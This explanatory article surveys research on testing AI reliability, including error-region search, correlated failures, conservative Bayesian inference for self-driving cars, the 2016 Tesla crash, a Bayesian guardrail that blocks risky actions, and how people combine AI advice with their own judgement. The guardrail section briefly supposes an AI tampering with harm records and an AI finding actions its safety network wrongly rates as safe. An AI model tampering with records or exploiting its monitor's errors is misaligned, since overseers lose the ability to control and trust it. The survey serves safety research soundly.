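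The random draws keep the algorithm checking regions with little data. Suppose one region has 5 errors in 100 cases and another has none in 10. With uniform priors, the second region has the higher draw 53% of the time, so it gets slightly more of the checks despite its perfect record.

Ji and colleagues tried this on image and text classifiers, treating each answer as a region (all the photographs the AI labelled "lizard", for instance). They measured how much of the test set an expert had to label before the method reliably identified the least accurate answer.

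| Test set | Possible answers | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 96.9% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 81.1% | 24.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups messages | 20 | 53.9% | 16.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 10 | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| DBpedia articles | 14 | 8.0% | 11.6% |

Active selection saved the most when there were many regions to search, but it was slower on DBpedia. The active method started with a weak prior based on the AI's own confidence, but this prior made little difference without active selection, so most of the savings came from active selection.

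Finding the worst region does not show that the others are safe. The algorithm soon stops checking regions that look good, so their upper bounds stay high. It also treats the regions as independent, and someone must define them in advance. A region defined by the AI's answer may contain a small group of cases that the AI nearly always gets wrong.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) searched the AI's confident answers for such groups. The paper defines "unknown unknowns" as cases where a model is highly confident but wrong. For example, a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may learn to tell the animals apart by colour, and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. Referring uncertain cases to a person won't catch this error.

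The method first groups cases with similar features and similar confidence. It then samples from the group with the highest total of two numbers: the group's average payoff so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has sampled less. The payoff is 1 for a confident error and 0 for a right answer, minus the cost of the label. Because a group can run out of errors, the algorithm gives older results less weight as it uses up the group.

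In one experiment, researchers trained a model on black dogs and on cats that were not black, then used an algorithm to search its confident "cat" answers for mistakes. The algorithm directed more of its checks to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs than to white cats, which the model had seen in training. It did better than checking the least confident of these answers or the photographs least like the training data.

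This was an easy setting, because the researchers had created the blind spot themselves by leaving certain animals out of the training data. Real errors may be more scattered. Stringham and colleagues found that most of a language model's errors lay outside the groups they had flagged. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if no recorded feature distinguishes the confident errors, their search can't beat random checking. It also can't find errors on kinds of cases that are missing from the collection.

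### Failures that come together

Two AIs can have the same expected number of errors but pose very different risks. Suppose one has a known error rate of 2% in some region, with independent errors. The other is untested, and is probably perfect in that region but has a 2% chance of always being wrong there. In a single use, each has a 2% chance of error.

| Over 1,000 uses | Steady AI | Untested AI |
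|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of no errors | Almost 0 | 98% |
| Chance of 1,000 errors | Almost 0 | 2% |

Which AI is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If any single error would be a disaster, the steady AI is far worse, because it is almost certain to make at least one. If a hospital could cope with 20 errors but not with 1,000, the untested AI is worse. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the untested AI's expected harm is about 48 times the steady AI's.

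It is easy to check whether the untested AI is always wrong, because one right answer rules that out. The danger is greatest when an AI is used many times before anyone learns the outcome, as when a software update reaches thousands of cars overnight or a missed diagnosis comes to light years later. Introducing the AI gradually, with checks at each stage, limits how many failures can happen together.

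Correlation between test cases also weakens the evidence from testing. If 50 clean test cases are five scans from each of ten patients, and the AI always gets a patient's scans all right or all wrong, the tester has only ten independent results. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from 5.7% to 24%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the correlation between test results as a second unknown, expressed as the probability that one failure is followed by another. Suppose a system fails 5% of tests. If the failures are independent, it has a 7.7% chance of passing 50 tests in a row. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next test, failures come in long bursts with long gaps between them, and the chance of passing all 50 rises to 73%. A tester who wrongly assumes independence will therefore treat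 a series of passes as stronger evidence of reliability than it is.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A uniform prior on the error rate is hard to defend for very reliable systems. Before any testing, it implies only a 1 in 100 million chance that the error rate is below 1 in 100 million, however good the engineering. A more optimistic prior may be just as arbitrary, and a record with few or no failures contains too little information to correct it.

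*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method suited to an engineer who can justify a statement like "I am 90% sure that this system meets its safety goal" but cannot give a probability for every possible error rate. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

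Let g be the failure rate that the engineers aimed for, w their prior confidence that they achieved it, and b the higher rate that testing is supposed to rule out. After a clean record, the worst prior puts probability w on a rate of exactly g and the remaining 1 − w on a rate just above b. Of all the rates that meet the goal, g is the one that makes a clean record least likely. Of all the rates that fail the test, one just above b makes a clean record most likely. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is no higher than b is therefore at least

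w(1 − g)^n ÷ [w(1 − g)^n + (1 − w)(1 − b)^n].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a well-known estimate for self-driving cars by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Using classical statistics, RAND calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads.

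The table shows how many clean miles conservative Bayesian inference requires for the same claim if the engineers aimed for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver.

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The reduction in evidence in the last row comes almost entirely from the prior. Someone who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs little evidence to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are. The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The case for such a confident prior would be much weaker for an AI without a backup of this kind.

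Conservative inference requires much more evidence than the classical method once failures occur. After 43 fatalities, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles by the classical method and 79 billion by conservative inference, even with 90% prior confidence. Conservative inference also never supports a claim stronger than the original goal, no matter how many miles the car drives without a failure, because the engineers specified nothing about failure rates below that goal.

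Changing the place or the software weakens the evidence further. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the claim there, and the company wants to use it in another. If everyone is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million clean miles in the new city, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The same calculation applies when the company replaces the software with a version it believes is at least as safe.

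Cautious assumptions also have to fit the question. The prior that gives the lowest probability of meeting a bound does not give the highest expected failure rate. After a billion clean miles, with 90% prior confidence, it gives an expected rate of about 1.1 fatal events per 10 billion miles, while another prior, equally consistent with what the engineers said, gives about 1.5. Zhao and colleagues warn that mixing up the two makes the result too optimistic, even though the analyst thinks it is cautious.

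### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) repeats Tesla's statement that the vision system mistook the trailer's white side for a bright sky, and argues that AI systems should estimate how confident they are in order to prevent accidents. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues propose more generally that each part of a self-driving system should pass its uncertainty on to the next.

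The official findings give only limited support to the idea that this would have prevented the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published them in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2017), which regulates car safety, separately looked for a defect in the car and found none.

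The car's emergency brakes would operate only if both its camera and its radar detected a hazard. The camera's software recognised vehicles by comparing them with a large collection of images of their rear ends, so it wasn't designed to recognise the side of a trailer. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing its path. The car's records don't show that the system identified the truck. Investigators recovered some camera images, but none of the crash, so they couldn't confirm Tesla's account of the bright sky or establish how certain the software was.

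The software also had no planned response to this situation. None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic in models up to 2016. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. The driver could also use Autopilot on this road, although Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps and no side roads.

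The driver didn't brake or steer. He had last touched the controls 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, when he set the speed to 74 mph. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB calculated that he could have seen the truck for up to 10.4 seconds, and NHTSA estimated at least seven. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention from relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

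A better uncertainty estimate would have helped only if the camera's software had registered something unusual and the car had then warned the driver or slowed down. A warning might have worked, since the car had chimed six times during the trip to make him hold the wheel, and he had responded each time before the louder second chime. But a system that treats every doubtful object as an emergency creates other dangers. Suppose a car meets a truck it must brake for once every million miles, and its camera is unsure about something harmless once every thousand miles. If the car braked hard every time, about 999 in 1,000 of its emergency stops would be unnecessary. NHTSA notes that manufacturers design these systems to avoid false braking.

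Carmakers already knew that their systems couldn't handle crossing traffic, so nobody needed an uncertainty estimate to discover this error region. NTSB recommended a simpler remedy, which was for manufacturers to prevent drivers from using such systems outside the conditions they were designed for. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla hit another truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019.

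### A bound on the probability of harm

A ban on certain roads works when somebody knows where the danger is, but for more general AI systems, nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action just before the AI takes it and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

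A Bayesian model normally averages the predictions of all the theories about the world that fit the data, which can understate the danger of an action if the correct theory is in the minority. Bengio and colleagues instead use the most pessimistic of the plausible theories. They rank the theories from most to least probable and call a theory plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

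For example, suppose four theories make these predictions about an action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 30% |
| D | 5% | 90% |

The guardrail's protection depends heavily on the choice of α. The average chance of harm is 7.8%. If α is 0.1, theories A, B and C are plausible, and the guardrail uses C's estimate of 30%. Lowering α to 0.04 adds D and raises the estimate to 90%. If α is 0.2, only A and B remain and the estimate falls to 1%, which makes the guardrail less cautious than if it used the average.

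The designer can use the mathematical guarantee to determine how small α must be. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If α is less than δp, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm from any action.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability, which starts at 1/p and doesn't rise on average as data come in. The probability that a positive quantity with that property ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δp. Since α is smaller than δp and the theories' combined probability can't exceed 1, the true theory then always counts as plausible, and the most pessimistic plausible theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

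This argument doesn't require independent data, so it still applies when the AI's own actions affect what it observes. The researchers prove that a simpler rule also works given enough independent data. This rule uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Both results make the strong assumption that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Like the engineers' 90% in road testing, this assumption cannot come from the data. If every theory on the list leaves out an error region, a dangerous action may look safe even under the most pessimistic one. A designer also needs to know roughly how large p is to set α. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for some theories with a probability of around 1 in 20,000.

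Such caution leads to many needless refusals. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Each action earned a random reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The AI had to learn which of 1,024 possible reward patterns was the real one. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

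The limit on acceptable risk also has to account for repeated actions. Even a guardrail using the true theory let many explosions happen when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If 25 actions in a row each carry a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The game defined harm clearly and had few enough theories for a computer to consider them all. In practice, the AI might learn from records of harm, which can be wrong. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it, and the two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A small enough α keeps both theories plausible, so the guardrail could block an attempt to tamper with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

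For a realistic problem, the designers would have to approximate the posterior, probably with a neural network. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in that approximation. An AI that searches for rewarding actions may find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

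## How should a person combine the AI's advice with their own judgement?

A doctor who has already examined a patient can treat the AI's diagnosis as further evidence and revise their own. How far they should revise it depends on how accurate the AI is and how much of its evidence they have already taken into account. The largest experiment on this with doctors suggests that they misjudge both.

### Bayes' rule for two opinions

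Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, and each wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so a patient the doctor flags has a 700 in 10,690 (6.5%) chance of having the disease.

Now suppose the AI assesses the same patients and its errors are independent of the doctor's. Of the patients the doctor flagged, the AI also flags 490 with the disease and about 100 without it. A patient flagged by both therefore has an 83.1% chance of having the disease. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that two opinions can justify a treatment that neither would justify alone. This is called complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either could separately.

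The calculation is easier with odds. The odds of disease start at 1 to 999. A flag is 70 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 70:

1/999 × 70 × 70 = 4.9, or 83.1%.

If the AI doesn't flag the patient, the second multiplier is 0.30 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.3, and the probability falls from 6.5% to 2.1%.

The second 70 is correct only if the two opinions are independent once the patient's true condition is fixed. In general, the multiplier for the AI's flag is

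P(AI flags | disease, doctor flags) ÷ P(AI flags | no disease, doctor flags).

If the AI repeats the doctor's answer, both of these probabilities are 100% and the multiplier is 1, so the second flag leaves the probability of disease at 6.5%. Treating opinions as independent when they share evidence or errors is called correlation neglect. Here, it would lead the doctor to put the probability at 83.1% instead of the correct 6.5%.

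Even a little repetition matters, for example if the AI repeats the doctor's answer for a randomly chosen share of patients and judges the others independently.

| Share of patients for whom the AI repeats the doctor | Probability of disease after two flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83.1% |
| 10% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 6.5% |

The AI detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people in every row, so testing the AI alone wouldn't reveal the problem. The probability falls so steeply because the doctor and the AI would both wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 healthy people if their errors were independent. If the AI repeats the doctor's answer for a tenth of patients, these shared false alarms become about 11 times as common.

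Real AIs rarely copy a doctor outright, but the same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both. To find the right multiplier, a hospital needs records of the doctor's and the AI's separate opinions on the same patients, along with the correct diagnoses.

### How correlated errors limit the gain

A program can use such records to combine the person's and the AI's opinions. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that does this, and it estimates the correlation between the two opinions instead of assuming it is zero.

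In the model, the person and the AI each have a score for every possible label of every image. These scores are latent variables, which means nobody observes them directly. The model draws the person's and the AI's scores for a label together from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with higher means if the label is correct. The gap between the means for correct and incorrect labels represents ability, and the correlation ρ measures how strongly the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

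The hidden scores then produce the observable responses. The AI reports a probability for every label, while the person gives one answer and rates their confidence as low, medium or high. The program first estimates the model's parameters from images with known labels. For a new image, it uses Bayes' rule to infer the most likely label from the person's answer and the AI's probabilities.

Combining the opinions of two equally able partners strengthens the signal by a factor of √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)). The table applies this formula to partners who are each right 80% of the time when choosing between two labels.

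| Correlation between the partners | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 84.3% |
| 0.7 | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

A second opinion is worth much less if it tends to be wrong on the same cases as the first. But when one partner is much weaker than the other, more correlation can help, because the weaker partner's scores are then mainly useful for measuring the errors the two share.

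To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, ovens and trucks and distorted each one at four strengths, which gave 4,800 images. They asked 145 people to sort the images into 16 categories and collected nearly 29,000 answers. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

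Because of this lower correlation, adding a network to one person could improve accuracy more than adding a second person, even if the network was less accurate than either of them. A person could also improve on the results of a network that outperformed them. However, the two had to be fairly close in ability. Combining a person with AlexNet, the weakest network, was sometimes less accurate than combining two people. The researchers counted a pairing as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is harder than beating a single person and a single network.

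Confidence ratings helped too. On the least distorted images, the combination was right 93.3% of the time when the program used both partners' confidence and allowed for the labels that each tended to mix up, and 89.5% of the time when it used only their answers. On the most distorted images, the figures were 74.8% and 63.6%. Asking people how sure they are is an easy way to get some of this benefit.

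The experiment shows what a program can do with two separate opinions, but the participants never saw the networks' answers, so it doesn't show how people use advice. The networks are also old, and their errors may resemble human errors less than a language model's do.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

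Byun and Wilder show that correlated errors are a particular problem for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is at a new task. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship to the truth, a cautious person can always gain by giving them a small weight. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

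γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise),

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If a fifth of the variation in the person's judgements is noise, the shared error has to be less than a fifth of δ. An accurate person can therefore safely use very little of the AI's advice, even if the advice contains useful information.

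Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the AI to reason differently from people. Only one of 12 prompt-task pairs made the correlation negative. In that case, where the prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, the cautious combination reduced the squared error of the human forecasts by about 6%, even though the AI was far less accurate than the people.

### A simpler method that did better

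The Bayesian model of Steyvers and colleagues is slow and hard to extend beyond two partners. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Roughly speaking, when there are two possible answers, each partner's confidence counts as positive if they choose the first and negative if they choose the second. The regression learns a weight for each partner from past cases, and the weighted sum gives the log of the odds that the first answer is right.

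Suppose the person favours the first answer with a confidence of 0.4 and has a weight of 2, while the AI favours the second with a confidence of 0.9 and has a weight of 1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which gives the first answer a 47.5% chance of being right, so the combination narrowly favours the AI's answer.

On the photographs from the earlier experiment, the regression did better than the Bayesian model. Yáñez and colleagues then used a harder task, in which 171 neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. All three models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a human opinion improved every model and every team of models. The regression again did better than the Bayesian model, although this comparison covered only three pairings. The regression took seconds, while the Bayesian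 model would have taken 12 or 13 days.

On the neuroscience task, adding a person no longer reliably helped when the researchers gave every answer the same confidence. On the photographs, the same change made no difference to the teams that included a person.

The regression's success isn't evidence against Bayes' rule. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the regression has the same form as the rule when the opinions are independent. If the partners share errors, the regression can learn smaller weights. Yáñez and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian model lost because it had to sort continuous confidence scores into a few categories, which loses information. An organisation with good records of both partners' past answers should therefore try the regression first.

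### When advice makes a person worse

Most people combine advice in their heads, without a regression. An ideal Bayesian reasoner could never expect to do worse by seeing advice, because they could always ignore it. Real people can. Amin and colleagues divide the benefit of advice into two parts:

benefit = information value − loss from misuse.

The benefit of advice equals its information value minus the loss from misuse. The information value is how much an ideal reasoner, starting with the same knowledge as the person, would reduce their expected loss by seeing the advice. The loss from misuse is how far the person's decisions fall short of that ideal. Advice makes a person's decisions worse when the loss from misuse is larger than the information value. The equation is exact for several common measures of loss, including squared error.

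The information value of the AI's advice depends on how much of it is new to the person. In the model, the person and the AI draw on a common pool of cues, such as symptoms and test results. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If an AI uses ten cues and the doctor knows seven of them, λ is 0.7. An AI that improves by using more of the same kinds of data tends to keep roughly the same overlap, so greater accuracy alone doesn't make a larger share of its advice new.

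Amin and colleagues work out what happens to someone who neglects correlation completely. Suppose the person is estimating a number, and measure the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up, so the person's expected squared error without advice is 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H). With advice, it is

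1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term would be the whole error if all the AI's cues were new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two errors shows that advice harms this person when

τ_A < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).

Harm therefore requires both an overlap of more than half and an AI that is weak relative to what the person already knows. In the table, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 0.7. All the figures are expected squared errors, so lower is better.

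| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who neglects correlation | Ideal Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

With the weakest AI, the information value is 0.500 − 0.486 = 0.014 and the loss from misuse is 0.512 − 0.486 = 0.026, so the person would do better without the advice. When the AI's precision is 1.0, the person and AI together do better than either alone. At 1.3, the advice still helps, but the person would do even better by adopting the AI's answer unchanged. If the overlap were above 0.75 in this example, someone who neglects correlation would never beat both the AI and their own unaided judgement, however good the AI was.

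The ideal reasoner gains little from the weakest AI because that AI reports a single summary that mixes cues the reasoner already has with new ones. Amin and colleagues suggest training AIs to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the user already knows. A doctor can apply this idea by asking what information the AI used that they did not. If the AI used only the X-ray they have just studied, its agreement should reassure them much less than if it had compared the patient's blood tests with thousands of earlier cases.

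The results are purely theoretical. They assume that the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is and ignores the overlap entirely, and real people may do neither.

### What radiologists did with an AI's advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. For each patient, they gave the probability of various abnormalities and said whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and the other in the heart and the centre of the chest.

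The researchers had radiologists read X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Every radiologist worked with and without the AI, and 68 of them assessed the same patients both ways. For 33 of those 68 radiologists, at least two weeks passed between readings of the same patient, to stop them from relying on memory.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system trained on about 224,000 X-rays that didn't use clinical histories. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who could also be wrong.

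The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own opinions raised this to 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, moved their probabilities 4.0% closer to the experts' verdict.

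The AI's advice made little difference on average because its benefits in some cases offset its harms in others. The advice helped when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and did harm when that probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been highly confident that an abnormality was absent. An ideal Bayesian would have benefited from the advice in all these cases.

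To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists revise their opinions:

log of final odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log of own odds).

The evidence from the AI is the log of the ratio between the probability of its prediction if the patient has the abnormality and the probability of that prediction if the patient does not. A Bayesian would set both b and d to 1 and adjust the AI's evidence for what the radiologist had already seen.

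The first error was giving the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. If the evidence is independent, the probability should rise to 80%. With a weight of 0.26, it rises to only 59%.

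The second error was correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This can make someone revise their opinion in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, the AI's figure is a reason for concern because it is above 10%. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious patch and estimated a 50% chance may be right to lower that estimate, because the AI rated the same patch as less suspicious. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while a Bayesian would have lowered them.

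In 22.5% of the assessments made without the AI, a radiologist who ignored the shared evidence would have revised in the wrong direction. For these cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' probabilities 0.042 further from the experts' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a Bayesian would have moved 0.085 closer. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this harm by itself, because someone who makes only that mistake revises too little but still in the right direction.

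Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the work, based on the radiologists' actual behaviour. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. For the lung abnormality, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost becomes very large, radiologists should take part in about half of cases, mostly without the AI. The best division would reduce harmful mistakes and save about $4.90 per case compared with using radiologists alone. It resembles referral systems such as CoDoC, which also assign each case to either the AI or a clinician.

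If the radiologists had been ideal Bayesians, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The recommendation to keep radiologists and the AI apart therefore depends on people's mistakes, and better training or displays could change it. The experiment also tested just one old AI, which gave only probabilities. An AI that explains what it has found might help radiologists recognise which evidence they share with it.

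### Do people always neglect the overlap?

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the team that developed the overlap theory, tests the theory on records of 315 online workers answering multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, saw an answer from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. Both models are now old.

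The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, a much better result than the radiologists'. Yet the workers also gave the AI too little weight, about 0.29 of the ideal, which is close to the radiologists' 0.26, although the two studies measured the weights differently. The AIs were right far more often than the workers, so even heavily discounted advice could correct many mistakes. The radiologists' AI, by contrast, was only somewhat better than they were and looked at the same image.

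The workers didn't neglect correlation completely, though the data couldn't show how far they allowed for it. The overlap was also small, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Kong and colleagues' theory implies that someone who ignores overlap and gives the AI a weight of β risks harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, which is about 86% for a weight of 0.29. Giving an AI too little weight can therefore protect people from counting the same evidence twice. If the overlap is high, persuading them to trust the AI fully could make them worse off.

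Workers would have been more accurate if they had trusted GPT-4o, the better AI, more often. They were right 85.1% of the time with its help, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. For Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, apparently because workers could read Llama's reasoning and so judge when to believe it better than the rule could from confidence and record alone.

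### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

People can fail to benefit from advice because they follow it too often or too rarely, or follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these mistakes using a rational Bayesian decision-maker, who must choose between the person's original answer and the AI's.

For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 routine questions but only 30% of the 50 unusual ones.

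| Kind of question | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Unusual | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The rational decision-maker can tell the two kinds of question apart, follows the AI only on the routine ones, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Always following the AI would get 60 right, and never following it would get 40. The higher of these, 60, is the baseline a person has to beat to show complementarity.

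Suppose the person follows the AI on 60 of the questions, chosen without regard to whether they are routine or unusual. They can expect to get 52 right, which is 28 short of the ideal. To explain the gap, Guo and colleagues ask how well a rational decision-maker would do if they had to follow the AI exactly 60 times. They would follow it on all 50 routine questions and 10 unusual ones, and get 45 + 3 + 28 = 76 right. The reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often, is 80 − 76 = 4. The discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions, is 76 − 52 = 24.

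This person needs help telling routine questions from unusual ones. Advising them to trust the AI a little less would recover at most 4 answers. They followed the AI 60 times when the ideal is 50, so someone who looked only at the overall rate might conclude that over-reliance was the main problem.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants had answered questions from an American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw explanations of it. Participants and the AI together did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the AI.

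The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants also achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, which couldn't be seen from the original comparison with the person alone and the AI alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to be right, as confidence displays are meant to do.

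The rational benchmark is difficult to estimate when no two cases are alike. A decision-maker who learns from the experiment's own results can then, in effect, look up the right answer to each case, making the benchmark unrealistically high. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and testing the benchmark on data they hadn't used to estimate it, and reached the same conclusions. The benchmark also requires the person's answer from before they saw the advice, so a hospital that shows doctors the AI's opinion first can't measure either kind of loss.

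### Decisions without a known right answer

All of these methods need a correct answer to compare the advice with. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many important decisions don't have one. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust was well calibrated about which path was shorter, but that tells us little about whether they made a good decision.

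Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction between small worlds and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a large world, they may not fully know any of these. Calibration assumes that the goals are fixed and somebody can say whether the AI was right. But people often work out what they want while making a decision, and an AI's advice may change their goals, which would also change the standard for judging the advice.

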